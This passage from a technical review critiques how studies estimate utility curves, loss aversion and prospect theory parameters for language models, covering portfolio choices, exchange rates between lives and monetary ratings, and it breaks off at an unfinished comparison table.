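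Buchanan and Foster defend the quadratic as an approximation to many other utility functions. They cite *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (Markowitz, 2014), which reviewed half a century of research and found it generally supportive, with some caveats. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports that for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, the correlation between expected utility and an approximation based on mean and variance was 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. It fell to 0.880 for individual stocks, whose returns vary more. For one extremely cautious utility function, it was only 0.447 even for the investment companies.

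If the quadratic resembles many concave curves, however, a good fit can't show which of them a model has. For example, when returns follow a bell curve, a CARA chooser ranks portfolios by μ − ασ²/2. With α = 2β, this differs from the quadratic only by the term βμ². At β = 0.004, that term never exceeds 1.3 on the grid, while the βσ² term reaches 12.1. The two curves would therefore predict nearly the same choices, even though marginal utility can become negative only under the quadratic.

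A positive β doesn't even rule out a partly convex curve. The median prospect theory curve from 1992, for example, is convex for losses. If probability weighting is left out and each portfolio is a coin toss between returns one standard deviation above and below the average, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% has a value of 1.4 when the deviation is 20% and −2.9 when it is 30%. A lower deviation gives a higher value at every expected return on the grid, so a chooser with this curve would look risk-averse too.

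### A curve for money or a dislike of deviation

The models may also have used a rule that involves no utility curve. For example, they may have chosen the portfolio with the higher ratio of return to standard deviation, or the one with the higher return after subtracting a fixed fraction of the standard deviation. Either rule would usually lead a model to reject a higher standard deviation unless the return rose enough, so the regression would probably give a positive β. A model could have learned such a rule from financial writing, which routinely treats standard deviation as a measure of risk that investors should dislike.

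Buchanan and Foster did not fit any of these alternatives. In their appendices, they varied the wording, the menus and whether the model reasons first, but they used the same quadratic form for every estimate of β.

The changes in wording still provide some evidence, because a utility curve for money should not depend on a prompt's wording or layout. One alternative prompt put the same numbers in a compact list, and the other replaced words such as "choose" with "select".

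| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact list | β, reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

All 21 estimates of β are positive, so their sign is more reliable than their size. Gemma 4 barely changed between prompts, but Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to almost risk-neutral when the prompt became a compact list. For Llama at least, β reflects the particular prompt more than a stable attitude to money.

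Reasoning before answering also changed the estimates for the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, though all four stayed risk-averse. It lowered β from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but raised β from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 8B.

### Why lotteries could give a different answer

Converting β into an approximate CRRA parameter, r, allows these results to be compared with lottery studies. If the return applies to all of a chooser's wealth, a CRRA curve is close to a quadratic with β = r/200 when returns are near zero. Bernoulli's logarithm (r = 1) corresponds to β = 0.005, and the twelve estimates correspond to r between about 0.6 and 2.3. The conversion is rough. Markowitz found that approximations centred on a zero return are usually less accurate than those centred on the expected return,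 especially when returns are extreme.

GPT-4o's value is about 1.4, within the range of 0.36 to 1.62 it produced when imitating survey respondents in four cities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate is about 1.8 with the original prompt and 0.03 with the compact list, compared with 3.53 in Wang and colleagues' lottery experiment. GPT-4o mini's results differ more fundamentally between experiments. It was clearly risk-averse about portfolios, but in Marks and Vollberg's gambles it took the risky option about half the time, even when the sure amount was worth more on average.

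A lottery prompt lists payoffs and probabilities, so the model has to work out the average and the spread itself, while the portfolio prompt states both. In lotteries, many newer models seem to calculate the averages and pick the option with the higher one. In the portfolio choices, every model gave weight to the standard deviation, even though comparing only the averages would have been easy and would have produced a β of zero. The same model could therefore look nearly risk-neutral in a lottery and risk-averse in a portfolio choice, without any change in how much it values extra money.

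Most of the portfolios could easily lose money over a year, while Wang and colleagues' lotteries paid only gains, so loss aversion could make a model cautious about the portfolios but have no effect on its lottery choices. The portfolio prompt also concerns a year's investments instead of a single small bet. In *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, the slides for an earlier talk, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat whether their results carry over to other kinds of choice as a separate empirical question.

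Researchers could separate some of these explanations by offering the same portfolios in both formats. A 5% return with a 10% deviation could become an equal chance of gaining 15% or losing 5%, and a 12% return with a 20% deviation could become an equal chance of gaining 32% or losing 8%. If a concave curve over returns explains the model's caution, that caution should persist when the prompt lists the payoffs without a standard deviation.

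## Choices between quantities and ratings of amounts

Lottery and portfolio studies infer a utility curve from choices about risk. Researchers have also used two simpler methods, asking a model which of two guaranteed quantities it prefers or how good or bad a single amount of money would feel. Both can produce curves that flatten faster than most lottery estimates. But the flattening depends heavily on the method, and it may have little to do with how much a model values an extra unit.

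### Logarithmic curves for quantities

Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities of different goods, such as lives saved in various countries or extra years of healthy life for various people. They estimated a separate utility for each outcome with the Thurstonian rule. Then, for each good, they drew a curve through the utilities of its different quantities:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, b is the utility of one unit, and a sets how quickly utility rises. The table uses invented values for bicycles, a = 0.5 and b = 1.

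| Bicycles | Utility | Added since the row above | Added per extra bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 2.04 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 2.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Each doubling of the quantity adds a·ln 2, or 0.35, to the utility, so each extra bicycle adds less than the one before. Bernoulli proposed the same logarithmic shape for the utility of total wealth. It can't be right for very small quantities on offer, because the utility falls towards minus infinity as the quantity approaches zero, and hardly anyone would dread receiving a cent.

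Mazeika and colleagues report that a logarithmic curve often fits very well. For GPT-4o's utilities over amounts of wellbeing, the curve is very close to the separately estimated points. Their later analysis includes only goods for which the curve's mean squared error was at most 0.05, a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

When critics questioned the two-step procedure, the lead author replied that nothing forced the utilities to be logarithmic. This is true of the first step, which fitted each outcome separately. A curve that the fitting method didn't impose is better evidence than one guaranteed by a prior, as in some of Wang and colleagues' lottery fits.

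But a good fit to a logarithm does not rule out other shapes. Over quantities from 1 to 100, a power curve with an exponent of 0.1 differs from a suitably chosen logarithm by at most 3 per cent of the power curve's total rise. Mazeika and colleagues compared two families of curves for payments at different delays and showed that one fitted better, but they report only the logarithm for quantities.

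A fixed limit on the error is also easier to meet for goods whose utility hardly changes with quantity. For example, the blog post *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (arctotherium, 2025) later applied the same method to newer models. It lists some of the resulting utilities for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Sum received | Fitted utility | Added per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.265 | – |
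| $2 | 0.287 | 0.02 |
| $3 | 0.302 | 0.01 |
| $4 | 0.426 | 0.12 |
| $5 | 0.485 | 0.06 |
| $8 | 0.587 | 0.03 |

The fourth dollar adds about eight times as much as the third, so these six points are not concave. A straight line explains 94 per cent of their variation and a logarithm 84 per cent. The logarithm still passes the test, with a mean squared error of 0.002 against a limit of 0.05, but even a horizontal line would pass, with an error of 0.014. Six noisy estimates from a small model are weak evidence against a logarithmic curve for money, but they do show that passing the test can mean very little when the range of quantities is narrow.

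arctotherium also applied the same formula to numbers of deaths, where a should be negative. With a = −0.5, going from one death to two lowers utility by 0.35, and so does going from 100 deaths to 200. Each further death lowers utility by less than the last, which makes the curve convex in the number of deaths. Someone with diminishing marginal utility for lives would instead mind each further death more, because fewer people would be left alive. Using a logarithm for both benefits and harms is therefore closer to prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity than to a utility function that is concave everywhere. For GPT-5 nano, the slope for deaths in China was positive, so more deaths raised the fitted utility, but this is more plausibly a failure of the method than a preference.

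### Where the curvature comes from

Choices between sure outcomes only rank them, so the curvature in these fits has to come from the noise in the model's choices. Suppose a model chooses between a bicycle and a sum of money, and picks the money 30 per cent of the time when it is $1,000, 50 per cent when it is $2,000, and 70 per cent when it is $4,000. If the noise is the same for all three sums, the Thurstonian rule turns these percentages into equally spaced utilities. Each doubling of the money then adds the same amount of utility, so the curve for money is logarithmic.

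If the model instead always took the bicycle over $1,000 and always took $2,000 over the bicycle, its answers would give only a ranking. The spacing of the utilities would then depend on which other outcomes fell between the two sums and on how the fitting program treats unanimous answers. The shape of the curve could also depend on which quantities the researcher tests. If the program spaces the utilities evenly, the curve will look logarithmic for quantities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units but linear for 1, 2, 3 and 4.

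The noise may also reflect how models represent numbers more than how they value amounts. Under Weber's law, people's ability to tell magnitudes apart depends mostly on their ratio, so 10 and 20 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reviews experiments in which young children, asked to place numbers along a line, spaced them roughly logarithmically. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but the logarithmic pattern persists when people estimate or deal with large numbers. The paper finds a similar compression in language models' internal representations of numbers, with larger numbers closer together.

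A model with such an encoding could produce a logarithmic utility curve even if it valued every unit equally. It would represent the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 bicycles as about as large as the difference between one and two, and its choice probabilities would reflect this. The explanation is uncertain because researchers disagree about the encoding. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites earlier papers whose titles report that models encode the value of numbers linearly, or digit by digit in base 10. A model with a compressed encoding could also still recognise that 2,000 is more than 1,000. According to one critic who reran the experiments, models seem to get such comparisons right when asked directly. The compression would matter mainly when a model weighs a quantity of one good against a quantity of another.

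Lotteries can test whether the curve measures more than noise. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. If this held for the logarithmic curves too, those curves would predict choices under risk. For example, a model with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between an even chance of $50 or $150 and a certain payment of about $87, which is 13 per cent below the average payout of $100. The percentage would stay the same if both payouts were multiplied by the same amount.

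In Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment, which used these same gambles, four of the newer models had discounts of at most 10 per cent at $10 and of 8 to 24 per cent at $10 million. A logarithm roughly fits some models at very large stakes but predicts too much caution at small ones. The comparison is indirect because Mazeika and colleagues tested an older generation of models, but it does not support the idea that one logarithmic curve describes both kinds of choice.

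### From curves to exchange rates

Two fitted curves imply an exchange rate between the goods. Suppose books have the same slope as bicycles, a = 0.5, but b = 0. Then N books are as good as one bicycle when 0.5·ln(N) = 1, which gives N = e², or about 7.4. Because the slopes are equal, the rate is the same at every quantity, so ten bicycles are worth about 74 books.

When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. If a is 0.4 for books, one bicycle is worth about 12 books, but ten bicycles are worth 217, or nearly 22 each. Mazeika and colleagues reduced such cases to one number by combining comparisons in both directions.

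Flat curves also make the exchange rate extremely sensitive to errors in estimated utility. Overestimating the utility of a bicycle by 0.35 doubles the rate when both slopes are 0.5, but multiplies it by 32 when both are 0.1. Very lopsided rates can therefore arise when a model's choices depend mostly on which good is offered and very little on the quantity.

In the paper's best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Critics objected to inferring a willingness to trade from a fitted utility curve. The model had only answered which of two imagined states of the world it would prefer, and had to choose A or B, with no option to reject the question. Nobody had observed it recommending military plans, ranking charities or setting safety rules in a way that valued lives at that ratio.

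One critic also thought the prompt was ambiguous. A model choosing between "600 people are saved" and "500 other people are saved" might treat the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that the people in the other option die. The critic reran the experiment with each option stating who would be saved and who would die.

| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
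| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

If the curves for the two groups have equal slopes, the vertical distance between them is proportional to the logarithm of the exchange rate. That distance shrank by about 70 per cent for the countries and 80 per cent for the religions.

The lead author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. He agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. His point about the wording is fair, but it also makes it hard to justify calling any one of these numbers the rate at which GPT-4o would trade lives.

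The paper's appendices report high correlations between utilities measured in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and with several phrasings of the question. These correlations show that the broad ranking is stable, but they are much weaker evidence about curvature, because curves of different shapes can be highly correlated. For example, a straight line and a logarithm have a correlation of 0.95 over the quantities 1 to 10.

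The fitted utilities contain some noise that asking the model to compare amounts directly would remove. In one rerun, the fit sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although the model would almost certainly have chosen the larger sum if offered both. The lead author attributed such reversals to testing only a sample of the possible pairs, and said that sums of money mostly fall into the right order when every pair is tested. The critic suggested assuming from the start that more money is better, which would make the estimates more precise without imposing a shape on the curve.

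### Rating one amount at a time

Ratings don't require a second option, and plotting them against the amounts gives a utility curve without any assumption about noise. But this method assumes that equal steps on the rating scale represent equal steps in value.

Marks and Vollberg asked ten models how winning or losing various sums would feel. In each prompt, the model was about to pick one of two shapes at random. One shape would win (or lose) a stated sum, and the other would bring nothing. The model rated how it would feel if it won or lost, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They used 20 sums between £0.20 and £12, each as both a gain and a loss. For nine of the models, they ran the task 30 times, with a separate prompt for each rating.

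To the ratings they fitted power curves:

v(x) = β₁·x^ρ₁ for gains

v(x) = −β₂·|x|^ρ₂ for losses

β is the strength of the rating at £1. As in prospect theory, an exponent ρ below 1 means diminishing sensitivity.

| Model | Rating of winning £1 | Rating of losing £1 | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | −17.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | −13.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
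| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | −21.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | −23.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | −8.0 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | −29.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | −12.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | −15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.7 | −23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

All the exponents lie between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices. With an exponent of 0.2, a prize has to be 32 times as large to double the rating. GPT-4o mini's curve is almost a step, because it rates a win of 20 pence at about 46 out of 50 and so can rate a win of £12 at most about 4 points higher.

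The exponents for losses are also below 1. Taken at face value, the ratings therefore follow the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which diminishing marginal utility holds for gains but not for losses.

The models' ratings differ from prospect theory in one respect. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, a pattern Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. People who did a similar task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally.

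The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, a base model without instruction training, also rated gains more strongly than losses, averaging 36.9 for gains and −28.3 for losses at £1. Training models to be agreeable is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the asymmetry could come from written language, in which positive emotion words outnumber negative ones. They treat the base model's result as preliminary because the model answered slightly different prompts in an earlier experiment and is no longer available from the provider.

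### Rating amounts side by side

Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, rated the amounts in two other versions of the task. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes for the model to rate together. Marks and Vollberg then repeated all three versions with share prices that had risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 per cent. Each cell below gives the exponent for gains and then for losses.

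| Model and task | Rated alone | Earlier answers in view | Rated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambling | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gambling | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

The curves became almost straight when the amounts were rated together. When Kimi K2.5 rated gambling wins one at a time, the eleventh pound added about a fifth as much to the rating as the second. When it rated them together, the eleventh added 92 per cent as much.

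The runs in the middle column, where the model could see its earlier answers, varied a lot. Some produced a straight line, some a near-step, and others a curve that rose steadily before levelling off. An exponent of about 0.5 describes the average across these runs better than it describes a typical one.

Letting the models compare outcomes also weakened their preference for gains, though less consistently. In the gambling task, when the models rated all the outcomes together, GPT-5 nano no longer showed the preference, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. With share prices, neither model showed a clear difference between gains and losses when it could compare outcomes.

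GPT-5 nano's line is straight because the model often returned the amount itself as the rating, rounded to a whole number. It did this in 25 of the 30 runs of the gambling task, where it rated winning £12 as 12 and losing £12 as −12, and in 13 of the 30 runs with share prices. These are legitimate answers, and Marks and Vollberg kept them, but a model that copies the numbers will produce a straight line whatever the amounts are worth to it.

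The limited scale is another possible cause of the curvature, since a model that has rated £1 at 45 can't rate £10 ten times as high. But the scale's limits alone do not force a curve, because the ratings were nearly linear on the same −50 to 50 scale when the models rated everything together. In that case, the model can see the largest amount and leave room for it. Testing a wider or unlimited scale would show whether the isolated ratings stay so curved, but Marks and Vollberg did not do this.

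When the models rated everything together, they also answered in a different format, a bare list of numbers. The change in format can't explain the whole effect, because the curves had already become much straighter when the models answered one prompt at a time and could see their earlier ratings.

### Whether the ratings explain choices

Marks and Vollberg had nine language models choose between sure amounts and even gambles, and prospect theory fitted best for eight of them. Their version of expected utility, the rival theory, was unusual because it applied the same power curve to gains and losses, with the sign reversed for losses. This made it S-shaped too whenever the exponent was below 1. It was in effect prospect theory without loss aversion, so prospect theory's better fit is not evidence that an S-shaped curve fits better than a concave one.

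Much of that advantage came from close decisions. When a gamble offered equal chances of winning and losing the same sum, the expected utility formula always predicted that models would accept half the time, but most tended to decline. A λ only slightly above 1 is enough to explain this. When fitted to gambles that mixed a gain with a loss, λ ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other seven models between 1.03 and 1.19.

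The exponents from these mixed gambles look low for some models. Gemini 3 Flash's are both about 0.34, which makes its fitted function strongly curved, but the curvature largely cancels out of the decision when the exponents for gains and losses are nearly equal. The function predicts that Gemini will accept an even chance of losing £5 if the possible win is above about £5.60. A linear function with a λ of about 1.13 predicts the same switching point. The low exponents mostly describe how the noise in Gemini's choices changes with the size of the stakes, so they are poor evidence of diminishing marginal utility.

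The ratings predict very different behaviour from Gemini's actual choices. On Gemini's fitted rating curves, winning 40 pence scores about 33 and losing £12 scores about −32, so a chooser who maximised the average rating would accept an even chance of the two. In the experiment, Gemini took gambles whose average payoff was below the sure amount on only 6 per cent of trials.

Marks and Vollberg tested the connection by replacing the value of money in the choice formula with each run's own fitted ratings. This correctly predicted 64 per cent of Gemini's choices, compared with 94 per cent for the simpler version of prospect theory. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model that rates and chooses in separate prompts has no access to its ratings when it chooses. The better test is the version that kept the earlier ratings in context during the choices.

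There, the two models gave different results. The table shows the BIC for each explanation, where lower is better.

| Model and task | Own ratings | One utility curve for all runs | Separate prospect theory curve for each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambling | 985 | 1,393 | 819 |
| Kimi K2.5, shares | 787 | 969 | 771 |
| GPT-5 nano, gambling | 1,534 | 650 | 755 |
| GPT-5 nano, shares | 1,346 | 139 | 406 |

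For Kimi K2.5, the ratings explained choices better than a single utility curve fitted to all 30 runs, though the difference was not statistically significant for shares. But each run had its own ratings, so the formula could also capture differences between runs that had nothing to do with feelings. When each run also had its own prospect theory curve, monetary value explained the choices better than the ratings did, though only narrowly for shares. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings explained choices much less well than either kind of curve. Overall, there is no reliable evidence that the ratings explain choices better than monetary value does.

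### What a curve that straightens implies

Showing a model a list of other amounts doesn't change how much money it would receive, so if the model has a stable utility curve for money, the fitted exponent should be about the same with or without the list. A change from 0.2 to 0.96 is hard to reconcile with a stable curve.

A simpler explanation is that a model rating £12 on its own has no basis for judging whether £12 is a lot. It gives a fairly high number because winning is good, and it gives a similar number for £6. With other amounts in view, it can place £12 at the top and £6 halfway up. Marks and Vollberg note a similar pattern in people, for whom attributes that are hard to judge alone have more influence when options can be compared. On this account, the steep curve measures how hard it is to interpret an isolated amount and the straight one measures how easy it is to put numbers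 in proportion, so neither measures how much the model values the money.

The same difficulty could affect the logarithmic curves for quantities. A choice between 500 lives saved in one country and 600 in another involves a comparison, but the prompt shows only one quantity of each good. Those curves might straighten too if the prompt listed every quantity before each choice, which researchers could easily test.

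Lotteries, by contrast, always show models several sums of money at once. If comparing amounts makes models treat them proportionally, models should come close to maximising the average payoff, as many newer ones do when the stakes are small. Proportional treatment would not explain why some of the same models become more cautious when the sums reach millions of dollars.

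## Estimates of prospect theory's parameters

If a language model's choices follow prospect theory, marginal utility diminishes for gains but not for losses. Several groups have looked for this pattern by fitting all of the theory's parameters to models' choices. Their estimates differ widely, even for the same model, largely because the parameters are hard to estimate separately.

### Separating the parameters

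*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) sets out which gambles identify which parameters. Lotteries that only pay gains identify the exponent for gains, α, and the weighting of the probabilities of gains, w(p). If a lottery pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing, its certainty equivalent is X·w(p)^(1/α). A low valuation can therefore come from a low α or a low w(p), and to separate them researchers need to vary the probabilities or use lotteries with two positive payoffs.

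Lotteries with only losses identify the exponent for losses, β, and the weighting of unfavourable probabilities, but not λ. A sure loss of c is as bad as a chance p of losing L when λc^β = w(p)·λL^β, and λ cancels. Allowing for noise in the choices doesn't help, because λ and the noise parameter b both multiply every utility difference, so only their product can be estimated.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, show how badly this can distort the estimates. They tested 20 models and 360 people on three basic pairs of prospects, framed as gains or as losses. With the standard parameters, the estimated λ for several reasoning models was 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed. The estimated exponent for the people was 0.04, so doubling a prize would raise its value by only 3 per cent. When Ge and colleagues replaced λ with separate noise parameters for gains and losses,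 the people's exponent rose to 0.87. Both versions had four parameters and fitted about equally well.

Estimating λ therefore requires mixed gambles, which can either win or lose money. But a refusal of a mixed gamble has several possible causes. Suppose a model turns down an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100, and ignore probability weighting:

- **Loss aversion:** both exponents are 1 and λ is 1.5. The bet is worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 150 = −15.
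- **Curvature:** λ is 1 and β is 1, but α is 0.9. The $120 counts as 74 and the bet is worth about −13.
- **Noise:** all three parameters are 1, so the bet is worth +10. With b = 0.05, the model still refuses 38 per cent of the time.

Repeating the question identifies the noisy chooser, who accepts more often than not. To distinguish the other two, researchers can offer a choice between a sure $58 and an even chance of $120 or nothing. The loss-averse chooser takes the lottery, while the chooser with the curved utility function values it at about $56 and takes the sure amount. Researchers can also shrink the original bet to $1.20 against $1, which only the loss-averse chooser still refuses.

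When the two exponents differ, λ also depends on the unit of money. λ is the ratio of the disutility of losing one unit to the utility of gaining one, and this ratio changes as the stakes grow. If the second chooser's bets were written in cents, λ would fall from 1 to 0.63 without any change in behaviour.

### The first estimates

Ross and colleagues adapted Tversky and Kahneman's method, in which the chooser accepts or rejects each of seven sure amounts in place of a gamble. They used 56 gambles and asked about each one 100 times. Of the nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a competence test that required the answers to switch just once between accepting and rejecting.

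Both models were less risk-averse about gains than people are, and neither distorted the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking about losses, as prospect theory predicts, but GPT-4 was risk-averse about them, which makes its curve concave on both sides of zero. The prompts stated each gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged the models to use it.

R² was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo, but it is a weak test here because any sensible theory assigns larger certainty equivalents to larger gambles. For example, if a chooser with an exponent of 0.88 values a 50% chance of winning each of seven prizes between $20 and $200, predicting each valuation with the gamble's average payoff gives an R² of 0.97 with no free parameters.

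Prompts could change GPT-4's curve, though not always as intended. When Ross and colleagues told it not to be risk-averse, its curve for losses became more concave instead of more convex. A single worked example shifted its choices as intended, but when given one example about gains and another about losses, GPT-4 confused the two.

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia et al., 2024) also fitted prospect theory to language models' choices. Later studies built on both papers.

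### Estimates with personas

Liu and colleagues used the Ross team's method in the role-play experiment described earlier. Besides the exponents for gains, they report a λ of about 0.50 for Llama 3 8B and 1.03 for OLMo 2 7B. Taken literally, Llama's λ means that it weights losses half as heavily as gains.

These numbers are probably poor measures of either model's preferences. The printed procedure labels a gamble's utility as its certainty equivalent and compares it with the model's answer in dollars, without converting the utility back into dollars. This pushes the estimated exponent towards 1 whatever the model prefers. For example, the prompt offers a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100. A chooser with an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting would value this gamble at $129, but the printed procedure would return an exponent of 0.999.

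The same problem would turn λ into a conversion factor that keeps the formula's output close to the dollar amount, and the estimates follow this pattern. For all six age and gender groups in OLMo's results, the fitted parameters give a $100 loss a value between −101 and −102. Llama has a higher exponent for losses and a lower λ, which give a value between −80 and −91.

Liu and colleagues also misread β, treating a larger value as more risk-seeking for losses, although under their formula a β above 1 means risk aversion. They then trained the models to match personas' attitudes to risk. For personas who seek risk when facing losses, they counted a rise in β as an improvement, when by the formula it was a move in the wrong direction.

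Corazzini and colleagues ran 56 gambles on a compressed version of Qwen2.5 32B. With no persona, the exponents were 1.062 for gains and 0.932 for losses, and λ was 1.542. Under all of their fitted parameters, the model would accept an even chance of winning $83 or losing $100, and would need a gain of about $20 to offset an equally likely loss of $20. The fitted function is therefore not loss-averse over the range they tested, which was $20 to $200. They conclude that the model needs a gain about 1.5 times as large as the loss to break even, but this is true only at stakes of about $1.

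Whether the model played a man or a woman, λ fell to 0.800 and β to 0.600. With these parameters, it would accept a bet with even chances of losing $100 and winning about $9. A failed fit is a more likely explanation than a real preference, especially because the three parameters for losses are suspiciously round numbers.

### Larger models and an unstable λ

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, checked whether the theory fit before interpreting its parameters. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from a study of Vietnamese households, 28 with only gains and seven with both gains and losses, and sampled 256 choices for each pair. They used a single exponent, σ, for gains and losses. They called a fit reliable if the predicted choice shares differed from the actual ones by at most 20 percentage points on average and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10.

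Five of the seven models passed. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed, with average errors of 33 and 26 points. The theory tended to fit larger models better, but not consistently. Within the Qwen family, the pseudo-R² was 0.116 for the 7B model, 0.067 for the 14B and 0.225 for the 32B. The 7B model had the smallest average error, 5 points, despite its low pseudo-R². This suggests that its answers were close to random and that the theory accurately captured that randomness.

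The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, the limits of the search. Two models were at the lower limit and GPT-5 mini was at the upper. The choice of gambles contributes to this instability, since only the seven mixed pairs provide information about λ. With linear utility and no noise, the answers to these pairs change at λ = 0.29, 1.53, 1.71 and higher values. Every λ between 0.29 and 1.53 therefore produces the same seven answers, so the pairs cannot distinguish mild loss aversion (λ above 1) from its opposite (λ below 1). Any finer distinction has to come from how often the model deviates from its usual answer.

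The fit also lacks a separate noise parameter, so σ reflects both the curvature of utility and the randomness of the answers. In one pair, the safer lottery pays $40 or $10 and averages $19, while the riskier one has a 10 per cent chance of $1,700, otherwise pays $5, and averages $174.50. With linear utility (σ = 1) and no probability weighting, the predicted probability of choosing the safer lottery is e^(−155), so one safe answer in 256 is enough to rule out linear utility. With σ = 0.5, the predicted probability is 12 per cent. The fit can therefore account for a little noise only by lowering σ or weighting the probabilities. The seven estimates of σ, which all lie between 0.43 and 0.60, are thus poor evidence of diminishing marginal utility.

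The narrow confidence intervals don't solve this, because Wang, Lin and colleagues calculated them by simulating new answers from the fitted model, a method that assumes the model is right. Qwen2.5 14B failed their test of fit, yet its 95 per cent interval for λ runs only from 1.80 to 2.01.

### Reasoning models and induced fear

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used mixed gambles that are much better suited to estimating λ. They offered even chances of winning $5 to $14 or losing $5 to $14, in all 100 combinations of whole dollars, and the model could accept or take nothing. They fitted a logistic equation to the answers:

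P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + g·G + l·L)))

where G is the gain and L the loss. For small stakes, λ is approximately −l/g, the extra gain that compensates for one more dollar of possible loss. The constant c captures a general tendency to accept or refuse.

When Alibaba's Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their loss-aversion coefficient λ was close to 1. Their exponent for gains, estimated from separate choices between a sure amount and a chance of a gain, was also close to 1. Models that answered without reasoning often gave unusable results. In some fits, a larger possible loss made a model more likely to accept a gamble. Tak and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the task.

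They then tried to induce fear, which makes people more sensitive to losses, in two ways. The first was a prompt telling the model to act as a frightened person. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B then refused every mixed gamble, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. If loss aversion were the only cause, λ could be any value above 2.8. But the model could equally have been following a rule such as "frightened people don't gamble", and its written reasoning often discussed what a frightened person would do.

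The second method, which added a "fear" vector to the model's internal activations while it answered, had a more gradual effect. The model still responded to the size of the gain and the loss, but the gain had to include an extra fixed amount before the model would accept any risk of loss. If that amount is $3 and λ is 1, the model risks $5 only for a gain of at least $8, and $14 only for a gain of at least $17, so the required ratio of gain to loss falls from 1.6 to 1.2. A fit without the constant would show loss aversion that declines as the stakes rise.

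Fear also changed the fitted curves for gains. The exponent fell below 1, which Tak and colleagues interpret as stronger diminishing marginal utility, and the model appeared to underweight probabilities. These may be two descriptions of the same caution. Their weighting formula is w(p) = exp(−k(−ln p)^s), so the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning G is

G·exp(−(k/α)(−ln p)^s)

The certainty equivalents depend on k and α only through the ratio k/α, so halving the exponent α has the same effect as doubling k. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear makes the curve more concave.

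### The estimates side by side

The table compares the estimates with those from the students Tversky and Kahneman tested. Ross and colleagues plotted their estimates without giving numbers, so the table gives only the direction of those estimates.

| Model | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | λ | Measure of fit | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
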